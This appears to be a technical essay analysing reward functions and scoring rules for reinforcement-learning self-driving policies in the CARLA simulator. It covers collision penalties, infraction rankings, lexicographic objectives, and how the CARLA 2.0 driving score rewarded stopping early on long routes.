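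The trained programs did not take advantage of this. A basic version reached the goal in 5.3% of episodes in one test town, but had 0.02 collisions per kilometre. Khanzada and Kwon report that weak programs like this often ended their drives off the road, in the wrong lane, stuck or out of time. Another version never reached the goal in either town and averaged about 1 km/h, although standing still reduced the reward much more than crashing.

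With no other vehicles on the road, a stationary car has nothing nearby to hit, whereas a car stuck in traffic could easily cause a collision for a small penalty. A program in an unfamiliar town may also simply fail to recognise where the road goes.

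## Ranking infractions by the size of the terminal penalty

Terminal penalties can also rank infractions. If hitting a pedestrian deducts more than running a stop sign, a car that has to do one or the other gets a higher return by running the stop sign. Jaeger and colleagues mention this use of the terminal penalty *T*, but add that *T* must be small enough that, early in training, it doesn't punish a policy for starting to drive. CaRL has only two levels, deducting 1 point for collisions and running red lights and 0 for every other ending. Simple arithmetic shows why larger differences are hard to add.

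### The largest penalty that still makes driving worthwhile

Suppose a policy crashes at a constant rate of λ crashes per percentage point of the route, and ignore discounting and soft penalties. For each percentage point it tries to cover, it gains about 1 point and loses λ*T* points on average. Driving therefore beats standing still if

$$\lambda T < 1$$

Over a whole route, the expected return is

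$$\left(1 - e^{-100\lambda}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} - T\right)$$

The first factor is the probability of crashing before the destination. It is always positive, so the sign of the return depends only on whether *T* is smaller than 1/λ, the average number of percentage points between crashes.

On a one-kilometre route, a percentage point is ten metres. Driving is therefore worthwhile if the car averages more than 10 metres between crashes with *T* = 1, or more than 500 metres with *T* = 50.

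A policy that crashes every 100 metres has an expected return of about 9 with *T* = 1 and about −40 with *T* = 50. A parked car gets 0, so with the larger penalty the policy can improve its return most easily by standing still. It then stops gathering the driving experience it would need to crash less often.

Soft penalties make the limit stricter. If an untrained policy drives so jerkily and far off-centre that it earns only a quarter of the usual points, *T* = 1 already requires 40 metres between crashes. Discounting doesn't change the limit if speed and crash rate are constant, because it shrinks future points and penalties alike.

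When several kinds of infraction have their own rates and penalties, driving pays if

$$\sum_k \lambda_k T_k < 1$$

A rare infraction can therefore carry a large penalty. Suppose a half-trained policy hits a vehicle every 50 metres and a pedestrian every kilometre. With penalties of 1 for vehicles and 50 for pedestrians, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the policy still gains more reward from driving than it loses in penalties.

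### The smallest penalty that puts severity first

The return of a drive that ends in an infraction is its progress minus the terminal penalty *T*. For every drive that ends in a collision to rank below every drive that ends in a lesser infraction, the collision penalty must be more than 100 points larger. The ranking then holds even if the collision happens just before the destination and the lesser infraction happens at the start.

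If the lesser infraction deducts nothing, the collision penalty has to exceed 100. On a one-kilometre route, driving is then worthwhile only for a policy that averages more than a kilometre between collisions. At a constant crash rate, such a policy finishes at least 37% of its routes without a collision, far more than an untrained policy does.

Each further level of severity adds 100 points to the penalty. CARLA's 2.0 rule has five levels among the infractions that end a CaRL episode: hitting a pedestrian, hitting a vehicle, hitting a static object, running a red light, and running a stop sign. If running a stop sign deducts nothing, hitting a pedestrian has to deduct more than 400 points. The policy would then have to average more than four kilometres between pedestrian collisions, even if it committed no other infractions.

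A penalty of *T* outweighs up to *T* percentage points of extra progress, but it makes driving worthwhile only for a policy that covers more than *T* percentage points between crashes. Raising *T* to strengthen the ranking therefore also means that an untrained policy must drive better before driving is worthwhile. Penalizing the parked car as well doesn't help much. For a policy that is almost certain to crash, the comparison between driving and staying parked depends only on the difference between the two penalties, and that difference must be large to preserve the ranking.

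The driving score doesn't always rank avoiding a severe infraction above completing the route. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes its route scores 50, while a car that stops after covering 40% of the route without an infraction scores 40. A designer who only wants to match the metric therefore doesn't need gaps of 100 points between terminal penalties.

### Ties and cheap exits

CaRL's one-point difference in penalty ranks infractions only when they happen at almost the same place. A car that leaves the road after 50% of the route has a return of 50. If it instead stays on the road and hits something at 52%, it has a return of 51. On a one-kilometre route, the extra 20 metres add two points, which is more than the one point lost for the collision.

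The reward deducts one point for hitting a pedestrian or vehicle, the same as for running a red light. A car therefore gets the same return whether it runs a red light at an empty junction or hits a pedestrian at the same spot. On the benchmark, a car that then finishes its route scores 70 after running the light and 50 after hitting the pedestrian.

A designer could break these ties without discouraging an untrained policy, for example by deducting the fraction by which each infraction reduces the driving score: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.4 for a vehicle, 0.35 for a static object, 0.3 for running a red light and 0.2 for a stop sign. But the penalties for hitting a pedestrian and running a red light would then differ by 0.2 points, which the car could make up by driving two metres.

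Unequal penalties also favour ending the episode with a less penalized infraction to avoid a more penalized one. Suppose a CaRL car can no longer avoid hitting a vehicle five metres ahead. If it drives on, it gains half a point and loses one. If it swerves off the road first, it loses nothing, so its return is half a point higher. With a collision penalty of 50, swerving would save 49.5 points.

Swerving may be the right choice if there is an empty field beside the road. The driving score has no infraction factor for leaving the road, so the reward and the metric can match in this case. But a training episode ends at the edge of the road, so the policy never learns what lies beyond it. If the car would then hit a tree, training adds no penalty for the collision, but the benchmark reduces the score by 35%.

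A large penalty also makes exits attractive when a crash is only possible. Suppose that halfway along its route a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. If it gets through, it can earn 50 more points. If it drives straight on, it strays from the route and the episode ends without a penalty. Turning has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a collision is below 50 / (50 + *T*):

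| Collision penalty | Turning is better if the chance of a collision is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 101 | 33% |

On the benchmark, a car that misses the turn scores 50. If it turns, hits a vehicle and still finishes, it scores 60, so turning is better no matter how likely a collision is. If the car would get stuck after a collision, it would score 30, and turning is better only if the chance of a collision is below 71%. A penalty of 20 gives the same 71% limit because a vehicle collision halfway along the route lowers the running score by 20 points. No constant penalty matches the score everywhere, since this loss grows with the distance already covered.

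Jaeger and colleagues' version of Think2Drive seems to give the car another way to avoid a large terminal penalty. A collision gives −1 minus the car's speed in metres per second, while straying 15 metres from the route gives only −1. At 10 m/s, the car would reduce its terminal penalty by 10 points by leaving the route before it crashes. However, getting that far away takes at least 1.5 seconds, and the car loses points for its distance from the route at every step, so leaving the route loses more than 1 point in total.

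An advantage of making the penalty grow with speed is that a car certain to crash still has a reason to brake first. Neither CaRL's reward, which deducts 1 point for a crash at any speed, nor the driving score gives it that reason. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise constant collision penalties because they treat a slow bump the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They suggest larger penalties for higher speeds and for more vulnerable road users.

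### When a collision is cheaper than leaving the lane

Penalties that depend on speed can still end up in the wrong order. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Exploration*, trained RAMBLE, a program that drives in CARLA from camera images and laser scans. Three events end its training episodes:

| Event | Term in the reward |
|---|---|
| Collision | −1 minus the speed in m/s |
| More than 3.5 m from the centre of the route | 5 times the distance in metres, but at least 20 and at most 25 |
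| Too little progress for too long | −10 |

Li and colleagues add these terms without weights, along with a bonus for the distance covered. The off-lane term has no minus sign in their formula, so as written it would give the car at least 20 points for leaving its lane. But they call the term a penalty, so the missing sign is probably a misprint.

If the term is negative, a collision at any speed below 19 m/s (68 km/h) carries a smaller penalty than leaving the lane. A car travelling at 36 km/h loses 11 points if it hits the vehicle in front, but at least 20 if it avoids the vehicle by moving more than 3.5 metres to the side. Both events end the episode, so later rewards cannot change this order. In CaRL the order is reversed, and leaving the road carries the smaller penalty. Below 9 m/s, a collision also carries a smaller penalty than running out of time.

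It is hard to tell whether this affected the trained program. On routes from the first CARLA leaderboard, RAMBLE hit 0.37 vehicles per kilometre. Roach, which gets its information directly from the simulator, hit 0.16, and two programs that imitate expert drivers hit 0.24 and 0.44. RAMBLE also started from imitation, and a filter removed planned paths that would hit static obstacles, so the penalties were only one of several influences.

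Leaving out a penalty altogether has a much clearer effect. RAMBLE's reward has no specific penalty for running red lights, and the program ran 1.76 per kilometre. No other program with a published rate ran more than 0.08. RAMBLE completed 98% of its routes on average, but its driving score was only 39, which Li and colleagues attribute to red lights and stop signs.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

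A ranking of infractions also has to include the option of not driving at all. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They assumed that practically everyone would prefer the parked car. They estimated the undiscounted return of both outcomes under nine published rewards, and the crash had the higher return under seven of them.

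The failures have different causes. The reward in the original CARLA paper gives 1 point for each metre of progress, but deducts only 0.00002 points when a collision wrecks the car completely. Another reward, for a planner that combines high-level decisions with detailed paths, deducts 50 points for a collision, but a car that stays parked loses more than 3,700 points before time runs out. One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash harms nobody.

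The two rewards that passed were for LeTS-Drive, a program that drives among pedestrians, and for a program that crosses intersections with a blocked view. The table compares four of the nine with CaRL and the driving score.

| Reward or score | Finishes | Crashes halfway | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA reward | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| Planner with high-level decisions | 550 | 175 | −3,711 |
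| LeTS-Drive | −31 | −2,342 | −120 |
| Intersections with a blocked view | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| CaRL's reward in CARLA | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| CARLA driving score | 100 | 30 | 0 |

(For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash, but their stated assumptions give −2,342, and so does the result they calculate from it below.)

CaRL's reward fails the test because it gives 49 points for the crash and 0 for the parked car. The driving score also fails, since a car that hits a vehicle halfway along the route and stops there scores 50 × 0.6 = 30. People would rank the parked car higher, but matching the metric's optimum cannot correct the reward's ranking, because the metric also ranks the crash higher.

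A benchmark compares programs that are all supposed to drive, in a simulator where nobody gets hurt, so it makes sense to give a parked car a score of 0. But this scoring means that a rising driving score is no evidence that a policy is safe enough for a real road.

CaRL would need a collision penalty above 50 to pass the test. On a one-kilometre route, a policy would then gain net reward from driving only if it averaged more than 500 metres between collisions.

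In nuPlan, the survival bonus reverses the result. A car that crashes halfway through both its route and the scene ends with about 50 points, while a parked car collects 60. The reward now matches people's preference for the parked car, though the closed-loop score is usually zero in both cases. But the bonus can also keep a weak policy parked, so passing the test conflicts with encouraging the policy to drive.

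### How often a car may crash

Knox and colleagues' second test measures how much risk a reward tolerates. They look for the share *p* of successful drives at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where *G* is the return. They convert *p* into the average distance between collisions. If the car crashes less often than that, the reward favours driving.

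For LeTS-Drive, *p* is 0.96, or one collision every 1.02 kilometres. For the intersection program, it is 0.83, or one every 110 metres. The other seven rewards favour driving even if every drive ends in a crash halfway.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers have crashes that the police record. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even LeTS-Drive's reward allows about 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre as they estimate for such a driver. The human figures are rough and omit unreported minor collisions, but this could hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

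The same calculation for CaRL gives the bound on *T* from the start of this section. On one-kilometre routes, the threshold is *T*/100 kilometres between collisions, which is ten metres with CaRL's penalty of 1. For the threshold to match the drunk teenager's distance between collisions, *T* would have to be about 200,000. The driving score has no such threshold, because it never falls below zero, however often the car crashes.

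### Raising the penalty during training

The usual defence of small penalties is that large ones stop the policy from learning. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. If the penalty is high, the algorithm correctly finds that the current policy is too dangerous to drive, and the policy may learn never to move.

They object to solving this with a permanently small penalty, because the right size depends on how well the policy drives. A penalty large enough to affect a policy that is just learning to drive has little influence on one that rarely crashes. They suggest either starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well or increasing the penalty during training. In the second approach, the designer chooses a final penalty that matches the level of risk that would be acceptable on a real road. Training starts with a much smaller penalty to aid learning and gradually raises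 it to the final value. Once the penalty reaches that value, the optimal policies are those of the intended reward.

The bound on *T* indicates how fast the penalty could rise as the policy improves. On one-kilometre routes, the penalty would have to stay below 10 while the policy crashes every 100 metres, and could approach 100 once the policy averages a kilometre between crashes. RAMBLE's collision rates add up to 0.43 per kilometre, or one collision every 2.3 kilometres. A policy with that rate would still gain by driving even if the penalty were 200, which is enough to rank any collision below any harmless ending.

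The drunk teenager's standard is still almost a thousand times stricter. If a policy stops improving long before it reaches the final standard, raising the penalty further makes parking the better choice again, and training could undo what the policy has learned. Parking may be the right decision for such a policy on a real road, but it is the worst one for the driving score, because a parked car scores 0. Knox and colleagues did not test the method, and they leave it to future work to show that a stricter reward is practical to learn from.

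### Strict priorities instead of numbers

A designer can avoid choosing penalties by ranking the goals directly. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule measures how badly a drive violates it. For example, a rule against harming people might measure the energy that a collision transfers to human bodies.

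One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. When every rule has its own rank, this is a lexicographic order. The drive that violates the most important rule less is better, and the next rule matters only if there is a tie. A rulebook can leave two rules unranked, so some drives are neither better nor worse than each other.

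Censi and colleagues show the effect of priorities in a planning experiment with left-hand traffic. A car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. The car cannot stop in time. If a single rule scores all collisions by impact speed, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path leaves more room to brake. If collisions that are the car's own fault rank above other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side. CaRL's reward in CARLA cannot distinguish between these collisions, since it deducts 1 point for either.

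Rulebooks still need some numbers. If two rules have the same rank, the designer may combine them into a weighted sum, and in another experiment the choice of weight changed the car's path. Censi and colleagues rank human safety highest but consider the other priorities open for discussion. They want regulation, based on public debate, to settle some rules and priorities, especially those on safety and liability, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups.

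Their planner compares individual paths, whereas reinforcement learning compares average returns, which makes strict priorities harder to express as a reward. Suppose a collision deducts 101 points, enough to rank every crash below every harmless ending. One policy never crashes but covers only 90% of its routes on average, so its average return is 90. Another finishes 95% of its drives and crashes halfway on the rest, averaging 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (50 − 101), or about 92.5. Training would favour the policy that crashes, even though the reward ranks individual drives as intended. A larger penalty would reverse this case, but a policy that crashes less often could then cause the same problem.

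Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep the goals separate instead. Their algorithms take several rewards in order of importance and look for the policies with the highest expected return on the first, then choose among those by the second, and so on. With collisions first and progress second, this would favour the policy that never crashes. It would also move training away from the driving score, which averages 90 for that policy and 96.5 for the other, assuming the car hits a vehicle and stops there.

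One version of the method estimates each action's future return separately for every reward. In each state, it keeps only the actions within a small tolerance of the best for the first reward, then chooses among them by the second. Another version adjusts the policy directly to improve the second reward while holding the first close to its best value, and automatically gives the first reward more weight whenever the first falls too far. The designer has to choose a tolerance instead of a collision weight.

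Skalse and colleagues prove that the version with separate estimates finds a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions and the tolerance is smaller than every difference between the values of two actions. Designers generally can't know those differences in advance. With a larger tolerance, the loss in the first reward is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times the tolerance with CaRL's discount factor. If the first reward is −1 for each collision, a tolerance of 0.001 could allow up to 0.1 additional discounted collisions.

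If this tolerance is practically zero, a safety-first policy should stay parked whenever driving adds any risk. If it is larger, someone again has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Abouelazm and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier lexicographic driving program, which needed a hand-tuned threshold for each goal and could not give two goals equal rank. They recommend rulebooks as a basis for rewards, but the successes they cite are in planning, not reinforcement learning.

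The method's guarantees also cover only the policy it eventually reaches, not safety during training. Skalse and colleagues' experiments show that even the final policy can go wrong. In one task, the agent crosses a grid with dangerous squares and has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. The version with separate estimates was the safest algorithm in the comparison but never earned any reward, like a car that stays parked. Two versions that adjust the policy directly were less safe but earned the most reward, so the outcome depends on the algorithm as well as on the priorities.

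In the driving task used by Skalse and colleagues, a car had to get through an intersection with dense traffic. The first priority was to avoid collisions, and the second was to reach the destination. All the algorithms they tested, including those that limit risk in other ways, collided about as often as an agent that acts at random, but learned to reach the destination more often. The researchers call this failing gracefully, because the algorithm moves on to the second goal when the first is too difficult.

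## When no available policy can drive perfectly

A reward and a metric can both be highest for a perfect drive and still rank imperfect drives differently. That ranking matters in CARLA because CaRL averages 64 points out of 100 and no policy it was compared with averages more than 73. A developer comparing two flawed policies therefore needs to know whether the one with the higher return also has the higher score.

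### Flawed drives in the wrong order

A car might hit a static object 10% of the way along its route and then finish without further infractions. Another might drive cleanly to the halfway point and stop there. Under CARLA's 2.0 rule, the first car scores 100 × 0.65 = 65 and the second scores 50. In CaRL's training, the first drive ends at the collision with a return of 10 − 1 = 9, while the second has a return of 50. The table adds two more drives and the scores under the 2.1 rule.

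| Drive | Score, 2.0 | Score, 2.1 | CaRL return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a static object at 10%, then finishes | 65 | 62.5 | 9 |
| Drives cleanly to 50%, then stops | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hits a static object at 10% and gets stuck | 6.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Hits a pedestrian at 90%, then finishes | 50 | 50 | 89 |

CaRL's reward penalises early collisions much more than the benchmark does, and late ones less. If the only available policies were one that passes obstacles with too little room and one that never pulls out to pass them, training could easily produce the second, although the first scores higher on the benchmark.

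The first and third drives have the same return, because nothing after the collision counts in training, but their benchmark scores differ by 58.5 points. Recovering from a collision is therefore valuable on the benchmark, yet CaRL's policy is never trained to do it. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) report in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that many of the blocked cars and timeouts on CARLA's long routes result directly from an earlier collision.

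### The best moment to stop

Under the 2.0 rule, a driver with enough infractions scores higher by stopping early than by finishing. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) worked out when TransFuser++ should stop to score highest. TransFuser++ drives from camera images and laser scans, and learned by imitating the rule-based planner PDM-Lite. They entered it in the 2024 CARLA challenge, where the secret test routes averaged about ten kilometres.

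Let *x* be the fraction of the route that the car drives, *L* the length of the route in kilometres, and *I* the infraction factor per kilometre, which is the number that multiplies the score for each kilometre driven. The expected driving score is then roughly

$$DS(x) = 100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

Route completion grows in proportion to the distance, but the infraction factor shrinks exponentially. To find the maximum, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

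$$\frac{1}{x} + L \ln I = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = -\frac{1}{L \ln I}$$

At this point the infraction factor is always 1/*e*, or about 0.37, so the best score is about 37% of the route completion there.

Zimmerlin and colleagues used the average length of the test routes, *L* = 10.295 kilometres, and estimated *I* = 0.43 from CARLA's validation routes. With these values, the car should stop after 11.5% of the route, or about 1.18 kilometres, for an expected score of 4.2, compared with less than 0.02 for finishing the route. Because both inputs were estimates, they made the car stop after 1.5 kilometres instead.

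The formula is somewhat too pessimistic about driving on. It puts the average number of infractions into the exponent, whereas the benchmark averages the scores, and a few lucky drives can raise that average a lot. A calculation by Jaeger and colleagues shows the size of the effect. They imagined a car that meets 90 hazards on one route, handles each with a probability of 84%, and loses 35% of its score for each failure. It fails about 14 times on average. Fourteen failures give a score of about 0.2, but the average score over 10,000 simulated drives was 0.6. (They used this figure to question whether Think2Drive's published score of 56.8 could come from CARLA's unmodified long routes.)

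The same correction moves the best stopping point further along the route. If all of TransFuser++'s infractions were random vehicle collisions, *I* = 0.43 would correspond to 1.65 collisions per kilometre, each removing 40% of the score. The best distance would then be 1 / (1.65 × 0.4), or about 1.5 kilometres, which happens to be the distance Zimmerlin and colleagues chose.

They tested early stopping on the 20 validation routes in Town 13, which average 12.4 kilometres and have about 90 hazards each:

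| Program | Stops early | Route completion | Score, 2.0 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | no | 68.5% | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | yes | 11.5% | 5.10 | 2.27 |
| TransFuser++, trained without Town 13 | no | 50.2% | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| TransFuser++, trained without Town 13 | yes | 10.9% | 3.73 | 1.30 |
| PDM-Lite | no | 92.4% | 40.20 | 61.55 |

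Stopping early raised the first version's score from 0.96 to 5.10, although the car drove no better and covered a sixth of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues give the stopping distance as one kilometre, but 11.5% of an average route is closer to 1.4 kilometres. In an earlier challenge report, they found a similar rise, from 0.70 to 4.81.

In the challenge results that Zimmerlin and colleagues list, no program completed more than 18.1% of its test routes on average. The winner scored 6.9. They conclude that all the good entries stopped early, whether deliberately or not. Low completion could also mean that the cars got stuck, but CARLA's organisers later confirmed that teams had adopted the strategy of stopping early.

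### How many infractions make stopping worthwhile

Stopping is worthwhile if *x*\* is below 1. On the test routes, this happens when the infraction factor is below 0.907 per kilometre. A driver whose only infractions are vehicle collisions reaches that limit with one collision every 5.3 kilometres. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues write in *Supplementary Material for LEAD* that the trade-off arises only on long routes and that their own results do not rely on it.

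The incentive to stop depends on the number of infractions per route. With *I* = 0.43, stopping is advantageous on any route longer than 1.18 kilometres, so a bad enough driver has this incentive on short routes too.

CaRL does not seem to be such a driver. On longest6 v2 it has 0.36 vehicle collisions and 0.01 pedestrian collisions per kilometre, which gives an infraction factor of about 0.83. On a 1.5-kilometre route, stopping would be better only if the factor were below 0.51. This comparison ignores CaRL's other infractions, but the margin is wide. The flaw in the 2.0 rule therefore probably has little effect on CaRL's results.

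### A score based on infractions per kilometre

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score that replaces the infraction factor for the whole drive with the factor per kilometre:

$$\widehat{DS} = RC \times I, \qquad I = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d}$$

where *d* is the distance driven in kilometres. If the car commits infractions at a constant rate, *I* stays the same however far it drives, so the score grows in proportion to route completion. In the Town 13 results, stopping early roughly halves the normalised score. For that comparison they also cut each coefficient to a fifth of its usual value, for example from 0.5 to 0.1 for a pedestrian collision, because the new formula would otherwise have given much higher scores than the old one.

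Gerstenecker and colleagues later adopted the normalised score for CARLA's long validation routes, where a program usually commits several infractions. They kept the official score for longest6 v2 and Bench2Drive.

A perfect drive still scores 100, so the normalised score has the same optimum as the official one, but flawed drives score very differently. With the ordinary coefficients, a car that hits one pedestrian and finishes a ten-kilometre route gets 93 points, compared with 50 under the official rule. That is reasonable for a measure of how often a car has accidents, but it makes a single serious accident on a long route look minor.

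Stopping can still be the better choice if the rest of the route is far more dangerous than the part already driven. But after five clean kilometres of a ten-kilometre route, that would require an expected 14 vehicle collisions on the second half.

### CARLA's change to the 2.1 rule

CARLA's own remedy for early stopping was the 2.1 rule. In its announcement, CARLA attributes the problem to the "exponential nature of the infraction score" and describes the replacement as linear.

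The new formula is a reciprocal, 1 / (1 + Σ*cn*), and only its denominator is linear in the number of infractions. A linear penalty with the same weights would reduce the score to zero at the first pedestrian collision, so later collisions could not lower it further. With the reciprocal, a completed route scores 50 after one pedestrian collision, 33 after two and 25 after three.

To see how this affects early stopping, take a driver that hits pedestrians at random and at a constant rate, with *m* collisions expected over the full route. After a fraction *x* of the route, the number of collisions *N* follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events at a constant rate, with mean *mx*. The average infraction factor is

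$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{1+N}\right] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-mx}(mx)^n}{n!\,(n+1)} = \frac{1-e^{-mx}}{mx}$$

Multiplying by the route completion, 100*x*, gives the expected score:

$$\frac{100}{m}\left(1-e^{-mx}\right)$$

This always rises with distance but levels off at 100/*m*. The table shows a driver with ten expected collisions on a ten-kilometre route. The normalised score uses the ordinary coefficients, and the last column assumes stopping has no terminal penalty.

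| Stops after | Score, 2.0 | Normalised score | Score, 2.1 | CaRL return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the route | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 11.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 0.7 | 51.2 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Under 2.0, this driver does best by stopping after a fifth of the route. Under 2.1, it does best by finishing, but the second half of the route adds less than 0.1 points, so a poor driver has little reason to continue.

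CaRL's reward gives this driver the same incentive as the 2.1 rule. The driver gains by continuing, since it covers ten percentage points on average between collisions and the terminal penalty is only one point. The two columns are proportional, with the return exactly nine tenths of the 2.1 score. If *N* collisions occur at random points along a drive, the first is on average 1/(*N* + 1) of the way along. CaRL's reward counts progress up to the first collision, and the 2.1 rule divides total progress by *N* + 1, so the averages match before the terminal penalty, which reduces the return by a tenth.

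The match is probably a coincidence. It requires a weight of exactly 1, which only pedestrian collisions have, and collisions that are equally likely everywhere. The car that hits something early and then finishes cleanly violates the second condition, and the 2.1 rule still ranks it above the car that stops halfway.

Under the new rule, stopping early can still raise the average score of a car that keeps track of its own collisions, although CARLA expects early stopping to "no longer be valid". Stopping at a fixed distance no longer helps. If the driver in the table has had no collisions after 20% of its route, it has 20 points. If it then drives to the end, it can expect eight collisions and an average score of 12.5, so it should stop. A policy that stops at 20% if it has had no collisions, and otherwise finishes, averages 11.0 points, compared with 10.0 for always finishing.

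The gain is much smaller than under 2.0, where stopping at the right point multiplied this driver's score by eleven, but it is another case where maximizing CaRL's reward does not maximize the metric. In CaRL's training, the clean car keeps its 20 points, minus the one-point penalty, whatever happens later, and driving on adds nine more on average.

### Infractions that the car cannot avoid

The collisions so far have been the driver's own fault, but CARLA also penalises rear-end collisions that another road user causes. Jaeger and colleagues report that these collisions, in which another vehicle runs a red light and hits the car from behind, are one of CaRL's two main failures. CaRL's reward penalises them like any other collision.

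If no policy can finish the route without such a crash, the policy with the highest return may stop before it, while the policy with the highest score crashes and finishes the route. But as in the earlier example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, CaRL's reward favours giving up the rest of the route only when the crash is almost certain.

More often, unavoidable infractions lower both the best possible return and the best possible score. The gap between a program's score and 100 then overstates how much better any policy could do. It is hard to tell how much of CaRL's gap is unavoidable. In the example Jaeger and colleagues illustrate, the car tries to swerve out of the way but accelerates too slowly, so a better driver might have escaped. PDM-Lite has 0.18 vehicle collisions per kilometre, half of CaRL's rate, but it knows in advance which hazard is coming.

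Whether a failure is unavoidable also depends on what the policy can observe. Roach's picture of the road reaches only 8 metres behind the car. A vehicle approaching a stationary car at 80 km/h covers that distance in 0.4 seconds, which leaves no time to react. CaRL's picture reaches 50 metres back, which allows more than two seconds. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that TransFuser++ fails to yield to emergency vehicles approaching from behind because it has no rear camera and its laser scanner cannot distinguish an ambulance from any other vehicle. A policy with those sensors can get a perfect score on such a route only by luck.

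Zimmerlin and colleagues also describe a drive in which TransFuser++ hits a vehicle while turning, and a pedestrian then walks into its stationary car. A car can therefore incur further penalties on the benchmark while stationary.

Other benchmarks, including nuPlan, try to leave out infractions that are not the car's fault. Nguyen and colleagues explain that NAVSIM sets the collision factor to 0 if the car was at fault and 0.5 if the case is ambiguous. NAVSIM's second version also cancels certain penalties, such as the one for running a red light, when the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. These exceptions make it more plausible that some policy can reach the top score, which the argument for a shared optimum requires.

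In nuPlan, the top score is still usually unattainable, and Jaeger and colleagues cite simulation errors as a further reason. Replaying the recorded human path with nuPlan's standard controller scores 93.5 when the other traffic also follows its recording. The score drops to 80.3 when the other vehicles react, because their movements then differ from the recording and the replayed car cannot respond. CaRL scores 90.6 in the reactive mode, so the human replay is not an upper limit there.

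### Scores under the 2.1 rule

The most recent results on the long routes are still very low. Koran and colleagues ran TransFuser++ on the Town 13 validation routes under the 2.1 rule, without early stopping. They chose these routes because CARLA's official test server was inactive. They also added a module that watches the camera video and estimates the risk of a collision, and gave this estimate to the driving program as an extra input. The figures are averages over three runs:

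| Version | Route completion | Collisions per km | Infraction factor | Score, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TransFuser++ | 39.3% | 1.65 | 0.182 | 4.44 |
| With risk estimate, briefly retrained | 41.9% | 1.61 | 0.217 | 5.07 |
| With risk estimate, trained from scratch | 46.4% | 1.58 | 0.199 | 4.88 |

In the 2024 tests, TransFuser++ trained without Town 13 scored 1.08 under the 2.0 rule when it did not stop early. The higher score of 4.44 probably comes mostly from the new rule, because the car completed less of its routes than in the older test. The training and the runs also differ, so the comparison is rough.

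The score also levels off at these collision rates. If we count all of the original version's collisions as vehicle collisions and ignore other infractions, the 2.1 formula gives a score of about 5.9 at 39.3% completion. Finishing every route at the same collision rate would raise the score only to about 6.5, even though the car would complete two and a half times as much of the route.

Route length has a far larger effect. On Bench2Drive, where each route is about 150 metres long and has a single hazard, TransFuser++ scores 84. A program that handles most single hazards can still score under 5 on a route with about 90 in a row.

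The version trained from scratch drove furthest and had the fewest collisions, but it scored lower than the briefly retrained one. Koran and colleagues attribute this to infractions other than collisions, but they don't list them. If these were mostly running red lights, CaRL's reward would penalise them too. If they were timeouts or slow driving, which have no term in that reward, the version trained from scratch could have a higher return than the retrained one despite its lower score.

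## What the training experiments show

Of the CaRL and Roach rewards, only CaRL's has nearly the same optimum as the driving score. Yet in the first comparison that Jaeger and colleagues report, Roach's reward produced the better driver. CaRL's reward did better only when each network update used more driving data.

### Two rewards at two mini-batch sizes

PPO collects a batch of driving steps, called samples, and splits it into mini-batches. For each mini-batch, it computes the average gradient, the direction in which to change the network, and adjusts the network once. Larger mini-batches let more simulators run in parallel, because each adjustment can use data from all of them.

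Jaeger and colleagues trained five policies for each combination of reward and mini-batch size and ran each policy through longest6 v2 three times. The table gives the average driving score and the standard deviation across the five policies:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Roach's reward scored 13 points higher than CaRL's with the small mini-batch and 36 points lower with the large one. With each reward at its better mini-batch size, CaRL's led by only 4 points, which is within the spread between training runs. At this scale, CaRL's reward, which has the better optimum, did not clearly produce a better driver; its advantage was that it kept working when the mini-batch grew.

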